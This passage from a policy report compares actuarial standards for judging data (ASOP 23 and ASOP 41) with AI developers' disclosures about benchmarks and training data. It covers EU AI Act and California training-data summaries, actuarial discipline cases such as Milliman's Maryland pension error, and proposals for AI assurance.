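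Only six of the 25 slices have a reported agreement figure for their own language. The makers of a Hausa dataset had limited repeated labelling to protect annotators from abusive material. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason and recommend that dataset makers state it, along with whatever check they used instead. ASOP 23 has a similar rule for an actuary who decides not to review data.

Other problems were visible only in the details. TukaBench, a test of whether people can trick models into harmful answers, described 986 Hausa prompts but had released only 300. UbuntuGuard set a minimum score of 70 for its machine translations, but released its Hausa policy documents, which scored 66.37, along with its Swahili ones, which scored 93.30. Another resource advertised 101,014 labelled Swahili items, built from three collections that other datasets in the audit also used. A developer who tested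 a model on several of these datasets might mistake repeated results on the same posts for independent evidence.

The audit acknowledges that one person graded each slice and that nobody measured whether a second person would have given the same grades. The auditors found the datasets through targeted searches and by following citations, so the proportions may not hold for safety data in general. The specific mismatches are stronger evidence because anyone can check them, for example by comparing 300 files with a paper that describes 986.

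### Would more disclosure be worth it?

Actuaries, too, have complained about the burden of disclosure. When the Board consulted on ASOP 41 in 2010, 19 of 37 comment letters objected that the draft seemed to require a full report in nearly all circumstances. The Board replied that it hadn't intended this and added guidance on omissions. An actuary may omit items when circumstances make them unnecessary or impractical, for example during union negotiations, but must be ready to justify the omission. Omissions might not be appropriate if the findings could receive "broad distribution".

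AI laboratories could use the same dividing line. An engineer who runs a benchmark every night to check for mistakes shouldn't have to write a report on each run. A score in a product announcement reaches customers and investors who can't ask the engineer what went wrong, so it needs full disclosure. Kent wants a stricter rule for actuaries, under which a short presentation could omit details but the report behind it could not. That rule would work well for AI too, because a company could keep its announcement short and link to the report.

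Disclosures can also become boilerplate. "The data may contain errors" is true of every dataset, and a company could paste it into every document without checking anything. ASOP 23 partly prevents this because it calls for disclosure of the likely size of a bias, but only if the actuary can reasonably determine it. An AI standard should always require either an estimate or a description of how the developer tried to get one. A statement that engineers checked 100 random tasks and found 30 faulty is much harder to copy from last year's document, and outsiders can test it by checking another 100.

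Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, although EU and California law already require some developers to publish summaries of their training data. The 2010 version of ASOP 41 has no separate rule on confidential information. Its appendix only notes that the profession's code forbids actuaries from disclosing such information to inappropriate parties, and ASOP 23 refers to the same code. The exemption that the Actuarial Standards Board proposed in 2024 doesn't address cases where another actuary would need the secret information to judge the work.

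Developers can often avoid this conflict by disclosing the effect instead of the data. Suppose a laboratory finds 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions in its training data, and its model's score falls from 90% to 88% without those questions. It can publish those numbers without revealing which websites it copied or how it filtered them. Under ASOP 41, reports for different intended users may also differ, so a regulator could see details that the public version leaves out. If a developer can't disclose even the effect, it should say so and make a weaker claim.

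The Hugging Face studies offer limited evidence against the objection that hardly anybody reads documentation. Datasets with cards received about 95% of downloads, but popular datasets also attract people willing to document them. Downloads rose moderately after Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models that had little or no documentation, but a professional-looking page may have reassured people who didn't read about the model's limitations.

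Most policyholders don't read actuarial reports either. They benefit because regulators, auditors and examiners do, and one competent reader can find a mistake that affects thousands of customers. Kent cites these readers as a reason to keep reports complete. People who don't read the full documentation still need its most important fact next to the score. The laboratory with fifty wrong answers in its key could do this in one line: "93%, but errors in the answer key mean the true score could be 88% to 98%."

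## Training data summaries required by law

Datasheets are voluntary for dataset makers, but the law now requires many AI developers to publish a summary of their models' training data. The EU's requirement took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

### Who has to publish, and by when

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires any provider that puts a *general-purpose AI model* on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Such models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Providers of free, open-source models must publish a summary too.

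Providers must all use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission released it on 24 July 2025, and the duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave out information that they can't find, or could find only with disproportionate effort, but they must explain why.

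A provider must publish a new model's summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should be easy to find on the provider's website and appear wherever the provider distributes the model. If the provider keeps training the model on new data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a significant change.

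The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu's copy of the law.

The company that turned a base model into the hospital's diagnostic assistant might also count as a provider if it changed the model enough. Its summary would cover only the data it added, but would name the base model and link to that model's summary if one exists. The hospital could then follow that link to a description of the pre-training data.

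### What the template requires

The template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data in general terms. Providers list the kinds of content and the languages, and state when they last collected data. They also give the size of the data, but only by choosing one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Providers can volunteer a more exact figure, as the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) did when it reported 17 trillion tokens for its open model Apertus 1.5.

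The second part covers the sources, with very different levels of detail:

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
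| Web pages the provider collected | The names and behaviour of its *crawlers* (programs that copy web pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| The provider's own users | Whether it trained on their data, and which services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated them |
| Anything else, such as labels the provider paid for | A description in its own words |

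Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

In the third part, providers describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training and what they did to keep illegal content out of the data.

The Commission says it requires more detail about some sources than others to balance disclosure against protecting trade secrets. It reasons that licensed data need little disclosure because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about them, while public datasets need more because they are public anyway. Providers don't have to disclose how much of the data came from each source. A reader might learn that a developer used scraped forums, licensed books and synthetic text, but not whether the forums made up 5% of the data or 60%.

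Providers also don't have to list individual works. For websites outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a site. The digital policy group Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the Commission settled for "broad, approximate ranges" instead.

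### The first months

For months, the largest developers published nothing that resembled the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) collected what three of them had published instead. OpenAI described the training data for GPT-5 in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Google described the data for Gemini 3 Pro in one longer sentence, and Mistral wrote three sentences about Mistral 3. All three companies had signed a voluntary code of practice that acknowledges the duty to publish a summary.

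Open Future suspected that each company was waiting for another to publish a summary first, since nobody could fine them until August 2026. It also suggested that the companies may not want to admit how similar their data are. If every large developer trains on nearly all the public text it can get, their lists of top domain names will look almost identical.

In January 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla looked for published summaries using search engines and by checking model pages, legal pages and technical reports. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they found only four labelled summaries, all from smaller developers. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google,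 Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The researchers graded all five documents with 242 questions. Some fields in the template are covered by more than one question, such as the field for the provider's name and contact details, which has a question for each. An answer gets 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, and more important questions carry more weight. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a *transparency* score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a *usefulness* score. The researchers averaged the results within each part of the document and then across the parts. They left out questions that didn't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data didn't lose points for not describing any.

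| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Phi-4's document left out whole sections. It stated that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information where it should have stated whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data.

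Small differences in these scores mean little, because one person graded each document, another checked the grades, and the researchers chose the weights. An unweighted average of the published section scores would give Apertus 95.2% for transparency instead of 92.9%. The gap between Phi-4 and the rest is far too large for such choices to explain.

A high score also shows only that the developer filled in the form well. The template requires very little information about licensed data, and Bria AI trained its model entirely on licensed data, so it scored 87% for transparency without having to reveal much about what the data contained.

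### After enforcement began

Many more summaries appeared around the enforcement date. By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 and graded 38 of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Grades averaged around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

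The lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but didn't say which version they had used. Each version covers a different period, so readers couldn't look up which pages were in the training data. Some statements were too vague to check. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material, although it was well known by then that LAION-5B had contained links to such material.

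The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page that the lab keeps updating, now lists 80 summaries. The lab has graded 64 of them and believes that another 46 models should have a summary but don't. Six summaries got an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers much smaller than OpenAI or Google. The best-known companies did worse:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
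|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The lab's count of missing summaries is preliminary, and some cases are debatable. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol may not need its own if OpenAI built it on Luna with few changes. The lab treats them as separate models because both are large and advanced. The lab has also found more summaries from Chinese developers since early August, when it could find only one, from MiniMax. Its list now includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

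The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). It asked how the companies comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office had contacted developers who hadn't published the training data form or hadn't answered earlier informal questions (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

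There is no sign yet that the Commission has fined anyone over a summary. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, including information left out of the public summary, and it can fine a provider just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. But the Commission's AI Office plans mainly to check whether providers filled in the form correctly. It doesn't plan to check whether they used particular works.

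### California's version

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers who offer generative AI systems to the public to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data or where they came from, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned or processed them, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary has to be, and allows estimates and general descriptions.

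PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) compares early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both filings touch on all 12 topics, but neither names any dataset or source. They list broad categories such as public information, data from partners, user data and synthetic data. Both companies acknowledge that their data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic adds that it collects public data with a general-purpose web crawler.

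Other developers will probably copy these filings, because nothing in the law clearly requires more. In January 2026 there was no official guidance on enforcement, and a court challenge was pending. The challengers argued that the law is unconstitutional because it makes companies reveal trade secrets. The filings by OpenAI and Anthropic weaken that argument because they reveal almost nothing a competitor could use, but the argument would be stronger under a stricter reading of the law.

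### What an actuary would still not know

A well-written summary would tell an actuary who wanted to use a model which main public datasets it was trained on, and the actuary could then look up their known problems. For example, a developer that relied heavily on LAION-5B would have had to name the dataset and describe how the developer had removed illegal images. The summary would also name any models on the market that were used to generate synthetic data. This information helps with the parts of ASOP 23 that deal with sources and reliance.

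The EU template has no field for judging whether the data suit a use. California's law comes a little closer, since one of its 12 topics is how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. But a developer can satisfy that requirement by explaining that varied text helps a model answer varied questions, without considering whether the data are good enough for diagnosing patients or any other use.

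Neither law requires developers to report errors in the data. In the EU template, the section on processing covers only copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so a provider needn't explain how it filtered out bad medical advice. California's law requires developers to describe any cleaning and processing of the data, but not the errors that remain. ASOP 23 calls for actuaries to disclose unresolved doubts that could significantly affect the result.

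The laws also don't require developers to state whether they kept evaluation data out of the training data. Under the EU template, a public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A benchmark of 1,000 questions might contain 300,000 tokens, a millionth of that. A developer could therefore train on a complete copy of the benchmark and fill in every field truthfully without mentioning it.

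One field does help with contamination. Providers must give the latest date on which they collected data for training, and disclose whether they have kept training the model on newer data, so a reader can tell which benchmarks are too new to have been in the training data. But the date has to cover all the data. The lab criticises Anthropic for writing that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, because a reader can't tell whether Anthropic collected other data later.

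### The case for a narrower aim

Defenders of the EU template can reply that it was never meant to assess data quality. According to Recital 107, which explains the purpose of Article 53(1)(d), the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". An error rate would not help a novelist find out whether a company trained on her books. The AI Act deals with data quality separately, in Article 10, and only for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model also has no single use for which a provider could judge its data.

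This is a good reason not to require a general verdict on fitness, but it doesn't excuse summaries that are inadequate even for the novelist. The provider has to list her publisher's website only if it is among the top 10% of domain names, and in August the lab couldn't find a provider that had listed any domain names. If the provider got her books in a private dataset that isn't publicly known, it only has to give a general description. Open Future doubts that even a properly completed template will let people exercise their rights.

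The Commission also has aims beyond copyright. It states in its notice that the summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data, and may help researchers evaluate the model's limitations. The hospital's seller, which is one of those companies, might learn from a summary that the training data include Swahili, but not whether Swahili makes up a tenth of the text or a millionth.

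The Commission can revise the template, and could serve these readers better by adding a field for the benchmarks a provider searched for in its training data and the share of questions it found. Providers wouldn't have to judge the whole dataset. The field would fit the wording of Article 53(1)(d), since test questions in training data are training content, and it wouldn't expose trade secrets. The summary still wouldn't cover wrong answers in a benchmark's key, because those are faults in evaluation data.

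## Who answers for the judgement, and what happens when it is wrong

The training data summaries that the law now requires carry a company's name, whereas an actuary's report carries the name of an individual. The profession can suspend that person for careless work, and the client can sue the firm that employs them.

### The person who signs

Gutterman, of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), explains that a report must give the names and credentials of individual actuaries, not just the firm's name. An actuary who signs takes overall responsibility for the work.

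The person who signs must also be qualified for that particular job. Precept 2 of the profession's code of conduct forbids actuaries from doing work they lack the education and experience for. An actuary who has spent twenty years pricing motor policies can't simply start signing pension valuations. Precept 3 makes the actuarial standards binding, and Precept 13 requires actuaries to report what appears to be a serious violation by a colleague if they can't resolve it.

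Laws create much of the demand for these signatures. Maryland, for example, requires the board of its public pension system to appoint an actuary, whose yearly valuation determines how much the state pays in. Since 1974, federal law has required specially licensed actuaries to certify the funding of many private pension plans. State regulators require insurers to file an actuary's signed opinion on whether they have set aside enough money to pay claims.

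An actuary who signs a poor opinion can be disciplined. In June 2025, the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) reprimanded an actuary over opinions that a seller of short-term care insurance had filed with a state regulator. He lacked the necessary experience, and he had not documented his work well enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether it was reasonable.

### How a complaint proceeds

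Anyone can complain in writing to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD). Its staff usually send the complaint to the actuary for a response, and its chairperson and vice chairpersons then vote on whether to dismiss the case (with or without guidance for the actuary), offer mediation, or appoint an investigator. Under the ABCD's *The Rules of Procedure*, the investigator must know the subject well, and the actuary can object to one who is a competitor or otherwise biased. An investigation may take six months or longer, according to the ABCD's *What to expect*.

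The actuary has 30 days to answer the investigator's report. The ABCD can then dismiss the case, counsel the actuary privately or hold a closed hearing. After a hearing, at least five members must agree before the ABCD can recommend a reprimand, suspension or expulsion. It can't impose any of these itself, so each organisation the actuary belongs to makes its own decision.

If the motor insurer lost money because its actuary had ignored the 600 payments dated before their accidents, an investigator would ask whether the actuary had reviewed the file and disclosed the problem. An actuary can set a price that turns out badly wrong without committing misconduct, and may have broken the code by not checking the data even if the price turns out right.

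The figures below come from the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2023* (2024) and its summaries for 2024 (2025) and 2025 (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries closed | 16 | 7 | 9 | 716 |
| Dismissed | 11 | 2 | 1 | 432 |
| Dismissed with guidance | 3 | 2 | 5 | 121 |
| Actuary counselled | 1 | 2 | 1 | 90 |
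| Mediated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Discipline recommended | 1 | 1 | 2 | 61 |
| Requests for guidance | 119 | 96 | 114 | 2,056 |

These numbers are small for a profession whose main US association has about 21,000 members. Only three of the 24 inquiries open during 2025 involved an alleged failure to follow an actuarial standard. The ABCD's published examples of that year's allegations mention ASOP 41 and a standard on life insurers' reserves, but not ASOP 23. Actuaries may be careful with data, or their mistakes may rarely be discovered. An insurer that has overcharged customers for years because of a faulty file may never find out, in which case nobody complains.

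The ABCD spends more of its time on advice. Of the 114 requests for guidance in 2025, 44 concerned the duty to follow the standards. One actuary asked how to apply ASOP 23 when a new administrative system raised doubts about the data. Others asked about using AI tools in calculations, or about managers pressing them to sign defective price filings. An engineer at an AI company under pressure to publish a doubtful score has no comparable body to ask for advice.

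### Departing from the standard

The Actuarial Standards Board doesn't count a departure from ASOP 23 as a breach if the actuary discloses it, the reason for it and its effect. Gutterman adds that the actuary must keep the records needed to defend the departure.

Suppose the motor insurer has bought a rival whose claims file uses status codes from 0 to 9. The actuary should try to find out what each code means, but skips code 7 because the price is due on Friday. Doing this without disclosing it breaks the standard. The actuary could instead state in the report that code 7 was not checked because of the deadline, and that the price should be 2% higher if claims with that code are still open. The insurer can then decide whether to wait.

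The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended an actuary for a year in August, partly because he didn't disclose the nature, reason or financial effect of a departure from the relevant standard. He was valuing medical and life insurance benefits for retired workers, and the departure was in his assumption about retirement age. He also used four months of prescription claims as a full year's cost, and assumed that 50% of retirees would cover a spouse when the figure in his own report was 61%. He had copied a two-page template from a retired employee who wasn't an actuary. It is hard to think of a reason he could have given in the report for these choices, and having to write one down might have made him reconsider.

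Nobody seems to have measured how often actuaries use the clause, or whether clients change their decisions after reading a disclosure. An AI laboratory could abuse a similar rule without breaking it, by announcing with every new model that it had skipped the contamination check for lack of time. Under ASOP 1, actuaries should act in good faith and avoid strained interpretations, but a firmer rule would put a time limit on some departures. For example, the laboratory could publish its score with the disclosure on launch day, then withdraw the score if it hadn't finished the check within two months.

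### A code with two meanings

The departure clause doesn't help when the actuary is unaware of doing anything wrong. The actuarial firm Milliman began valuing Maryland's public pensions in 1982. The state's data used the code "00" for retired members on the normal form of pension. For teachers, that pension ended when the retiree died, but for judges and state police, half of it continued for life to a surviving husband or wife. Milliman applied the teachers' meaning to everyone, and so left out the payments to these widows and widowers.

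The mistake lasted 22 years, until Milliman had its Philadelphia office repeat the work of the office responsible for Maryland in 2004 and the two got different answers. Milliman promptly told its client that the firm had understated the pension system's liabilities by more than $130 million.

In *Milliman, Inc. v. Maryland State Retirement and Pension System* (Battaglia, 2011), a majority of Maryland's highest court held Milliman liable for about $73 million. Of this, $34.2 million was for contributions the pension funds should have received and $38.8 million was for the investment income they missed. An actuary testifying for the pension system said the loss would have been smaller if somebody had caught the error sooner.

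Milliman argued that the pension system's description of its codes was partly to blame. But the system had also supplied a booklet explaining the survivors' benefit, and the state board that first heard the case ruled that a confused actuary should have asked. Because Milliman had told its client that the data were, in its opinion, "sufficient and reliable" for its calculations, the board didn't let it argue later that they were deficient. A signed judgement about data can therefore determine who pays for a mistake.

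The board quoted ASOP 23 and a pension standard as evidence of what a careful actuary does. The Actuarial Standards Board says that departing from a standard shouldn't by itself be presumed to be malpractice, but a court can use the standards to help decide whether an actuary was negligent.

Milliman also argued that its mistake had done no harm, because taxpayers would eventually fill the gap. The board replied that, by that reasoning, an actuary could do the job by "training a monkey to punch random keys on a calculator". A valuation is meant to determine how much to pay and when. An AI seller could similarly argue that a wrong benchmark score does no harm because it doesn't change what the model can do, but the score may have persuaded a hospital to buy the wrong assistant.

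The court split four to three. *Maryland court ruling jeopardizes actuarial relations* (Smith, 2011) describes a letter in which Milliman's chairman suggested it was no coincidence that Maryland was already on its third actuarial firm since Milliman's contract ended. Actuarial firms may well charge more, or avoid some clients, if a small coding error can cost them $73 million.

In a valuation for the Maryland State Retirement and Pension System (2025), the system's current actuaries say that they checked the data for internal and year-to-year consistency, did not audit them, and are not responsible for their accuracy. Those two checks alone might not have caught Milliman's mistake, because the firm had misread the code in the same way every year. Comparing the data with the pensions the state was paying to widows and widowers would have been more likely to catch it. The pension standard the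 board quoted already suggested checking data against reported benefit payments.

### Errors that actuaries know about

Alaska's public pension funds sued the consulting firm Mercer in 2007 over errors that they said had left them $2.8 billion short, and settled in 2010 for $500 million (FactCheck.org, *Alaska’s Pension Fight*, 2014). Alaska alleged that Mercer had underestimated future healthcare costs and made basic errors in calculating statistics and entering them into its computer models (InsuranceNewsNet, *Mercer Settles Lawsuit With Alaska Retirement Management Board for $500 Million*).

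According to the lawsuit, as quoted in Pension Pulse's *Mercer's Little Alaska Problem?* (2009), Mercer executives discussed one error and decided not to tell the client. One of the firm's actuaries testified that the firm feared being fired. The next year, the firm allegedly kept using a figure that was too low, and an actuary said correcting it would have been difficult to explain. If this is true, the code of conduct and the actuaries' personal responsibility did not outweigh the firm's wish to keep the client.

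Mercer denied liability, and because the case settled, no court ruled on these claims. Mercer also argued that the funds had suffered no damage, because an estimate doesn't change what a pension plan owes (Compass Lexecon's *State of Alaska v. Mercer*). Alaska acknowledged that a stock market crash and rising healthcare costs had caused some of the shortfall, and it expected to keep about $403 million of the settlement after legal costs (PLANSPONSOR's *Alaska Settles with Former Actuary*).

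Clients can also influence actuaries by choosing among them. Glennon's *Illinois Pension Actuary Defrocked. Finally* describes an actuary who valued police and fire pensions for several Illinois towns. Critics objected mainly to his outdated tables of death rates, which made the pensions look cheaper than they were. A commenter on the article claims that a town could choose among contribution figures from three reports and usually took the lowest, which nearly always came from the actuary it had hired. This is one person's account, but a town with a tight budget does have reason to prefer the actuary who tells it to pay less.

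Glennon, who founded the website that published the article, also thinks that the profession's discipline is too slow and secretive. A critic of the Illinois actuary went public in 2014, and by 2016 the ABCD had recommended discipline. The actuary kept working for some of the pension funds until the Academy suspended him for two years. By Glennon's count, the Academy had suspended or expelled only 21 people in 43 years.

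Some secrecy is reasonable, because about 77% of the ABCD's completed inquiries have ended in dismissal and publicity could ruin an actuary who had done nothing wrong. The case for secrecy is much weaker once the ABCD has held a hearing and recommended public discipline. Clients should be able to learn about the recommendation then, even if the final decision takes longer.

### Reforms after Equitable Life and HIH

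Britain took some power away from the actuarial profession after the insurer Equitable Life got into trouble. Equitable had promised many customers a minimum rate for turning their pension savings into a yearly income. When interest rates fell, these guarantees became expensive, and Equitable tried to limit the cost by paying smaller bonuses to customers who used them. The House of Lords ruled against it in July 2000, and it stopped taking new customers that December.

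For much of the 1990s, one man was both Equitable Life's chief executive and the actuary responsible for reporting on its finances. An official inquiry under Lord Penrose found that other directors depended on actuarial advice they weren't equipped to challenge. A signature offers little protection if the person signing also runs the business and nobody else understands the work.

The government then asked Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. His 2005 report criticised weak standards and a lack of outside scrutiny, and recommended independent oversight. The following year, the Financial Reporting Council, which isn't run by actuaries, took over writing technical standards. In the United States, the American Academy of Actuaries still houses both the board that writes the standards and the one that investigates complaints.

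The Australian insurer HIH collapsed in 2001 with debts up to A$5.3 billion greater than its assets. A royal commission found that the main cause was its failure to set aside enough money for claims. HIH had used a central estimate of future claims without adding a safety margin, so even a sound estimate would have left it short about half the time. Since July 2002, Australian law has given actuaries a formal role in valuing general insurers' claims, and the rules have required a margin.

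None of this shows how much good ASOP 23 does. No study seems to isolate its effect, and one would be hard to carry out because the standard applied to US actuaries in every field from the start, leaving no obvious comparison group, and because errors that actuaries prevent don't lead to court cases that could be counted. Milliman's mistake began before the standard existed and continued for 11 years after its adoption. An office that independently repeated the calculation found it.

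### Who signs for AI data

No general rule requires a named person to vouch for a training set or a benchmark score. Research papers list their authors, and reports on new models may list hundreds of contributors, but none of these people certify that they followed a professional standard. If a laboratory publishes a score of 93% without checking its answer key, readers can complain to the laboratory but can't ask a professional body to investigate the person who approved the score.

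EU law will come closer for high-risk systems once the postponed rules take effect. Providers will have to declare that these systems comply with the AI Act, including the data requirements in Article 10. The declaration must give the name and position of the person who signs it. But that person signs on the company's behalf and doesn't need any qualification in judging data. Providers of general-purpose models don't have to make this declaration.

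Actuaries who work on AI are still bound by their existing professional duties. In the UK, MacLeod (2024), in *Regulatory actions arising from AMS Data Science review findings*, told the regulatory board of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries that more actuaries were developing AI and using it in traditional work. She proposed six steps, including a statement of support, better training and a review of the Institute's voluntary guidance, but none of the six would have created a new binding duty. A software engineer who selects training data for an insurer's pricing model may have no professional code to follow, although an actuary doing the same work does.

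### Attempts to build an assurance profession

*Assurance* is an outside check on whether an organisation and its products meet stated expectations. In September 2025, the UK government announced plans to help build an AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills its members need. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published that year, covers the competence of organisations that certify how companies manage AI. Their certificates show that a company has suitable procedures, but the company can still publish a score from a faulty benchmark.

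Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a method on two real systems. An assessor interviews the people involved, from executives to users, and is also supposed to collect the data, code and documents. The assessor grades each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall ratings, including one for when the assessor had too little access to judge. That rating is much like an actuary's statement that they couldn't assess somebody else's assumption.

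One of the systems labelled documents for a large company, which had already scrapped it. A manager said the business had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, and a designer said the team had built something nobody was asking for. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how it affected people who needed homes but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some of the early knowledge had been lost.

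These findings are useful but offer little evidence about checking data. Kim and colleagues didn't collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so the trial can't show whether an assessor would find wrong labels or leaked test questions. They also graded the first system on a scale they had designed using interviews about that system. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the centre that helped fund the work.

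Six experts who reviewed the method mostly thought it would be usable. Some worried that assessors' skills and judgements would vary, and one thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently have too little incentive to do so, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on them.

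### Whether the actuarial system would work for AI

Glennon notes that Illinois law reserves certain pension work for suitably qualified actuaries, so a suspended actuary can lose their clients. Nobody can take a similar right away from an AI engineer, because anyone may publish a benchmark score.

But actuaries owe much of this role to governments that demanded their opinions. American pension law required certified valuations from 1974, before the profession set up the Actuarial Standards Board in 1988 or the ABCD in 1992. A regulator or a large hospital group could likewise ask for signed statements about AI data before any profession exists to supply them. At first the quality would vary, and the buyer would have to rely on its contract if a statement proved false. Regular demand would give signers a reason to agree on standards and exclude colleagues who ignored them.

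Actuaries also have a shared set of methods, which AI evaluators mostly lack. One way of correcting ERNIE's scores for leaked questions ranks it first among four models and another ranks it last. An expert could defend either, so it would be unfair to discipline someone for choosing one. A disciplinary body could still act against someone who never looked for leaks, or who found them and didn't report them.

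The Maryland board similarly held Milliman's early work to standards of care that the profession had not yet written down, because it found that they reflected accepted practice. In AI evaluation, calculating a standard error and checking a sample of the answer key are probably close to being accepted practice. There is nothing close to an accepted practice for judging whether trillions of words are suitable for a model with no particular purpose, and a sensible person would refuse to sign such a judgement.

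Although AI is new, buyers could learn over a few years whose statements about data to trust, because a claim about an AI model is often quick to test. If a seller's signatory states that an assistant's exam score is a good guide to its performance on wards, the hospital could find out within months whether that is true. Insurers have decades of claims to compare with actuaries' forecasts, but feedback in actuarial work can be very slow, as Maryland discovered. Judgements about training data are harder to assess, because it is expensive to train the same large model again on different data and compare the results.

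Speed is a more practical difficulty. A pension plan may need one valuation a year, while an AI company can release several models in that time. A benchmark's answer key doesn't change when a new model comes out, so one audit can support many scores. The search for leaked questions has to cover any new training data, but the company can run most of it before the model is finished. Actuaries also face time pressure, and in 2025 some asked the ABCD how to follow the standards when it is severe. If a check isn't finished by launch day, the signatory can disclose that or decline to sign.

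An AI company could keep its training data secret and still let someone examine it and sign a judgement on it. Actuaries already examine insurers' confidential claims files in private and then give opinions that others can read. Confidentiality could, however, obstruct the investigation of a complaint. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline can ask an actuary for records, but an actuary bound to confidentiality by contract or law need only make a good-faith effort to produce the parts that aren't confidential, and people outside the profession can refuse to help. An AI company could use the same kind of contract to block an inquiry into the person who approved its data. Investigators would need a legal right to see the evidence, as the European Commission already has when it checks whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

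The person who signs would usually also depend on the company for a salary or a fee. Mercer allegedly hid an error to keep one client, and an engineer who blocked the launch of an important model could lose much more than a client. A company could pay for an outside review, but the buyer or a regulator should choose the reviewer, and the company shouldn't be able to replace a reviewer because it dislikes the reviewer's conclusion.

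## A data adequacy statement worked out for one benchmark score

No rule requires anyone at an AI company to sign a judgement about the data behind a benchmark score. But leading developers release many new models with a *system card*, a long report on how they trained and tested the model. A reader can use these cards to fill in part of the disclosures an actuary would make for a score, such as the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on SWE-bench Verified.

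### What developers report about leaks and faulty questions

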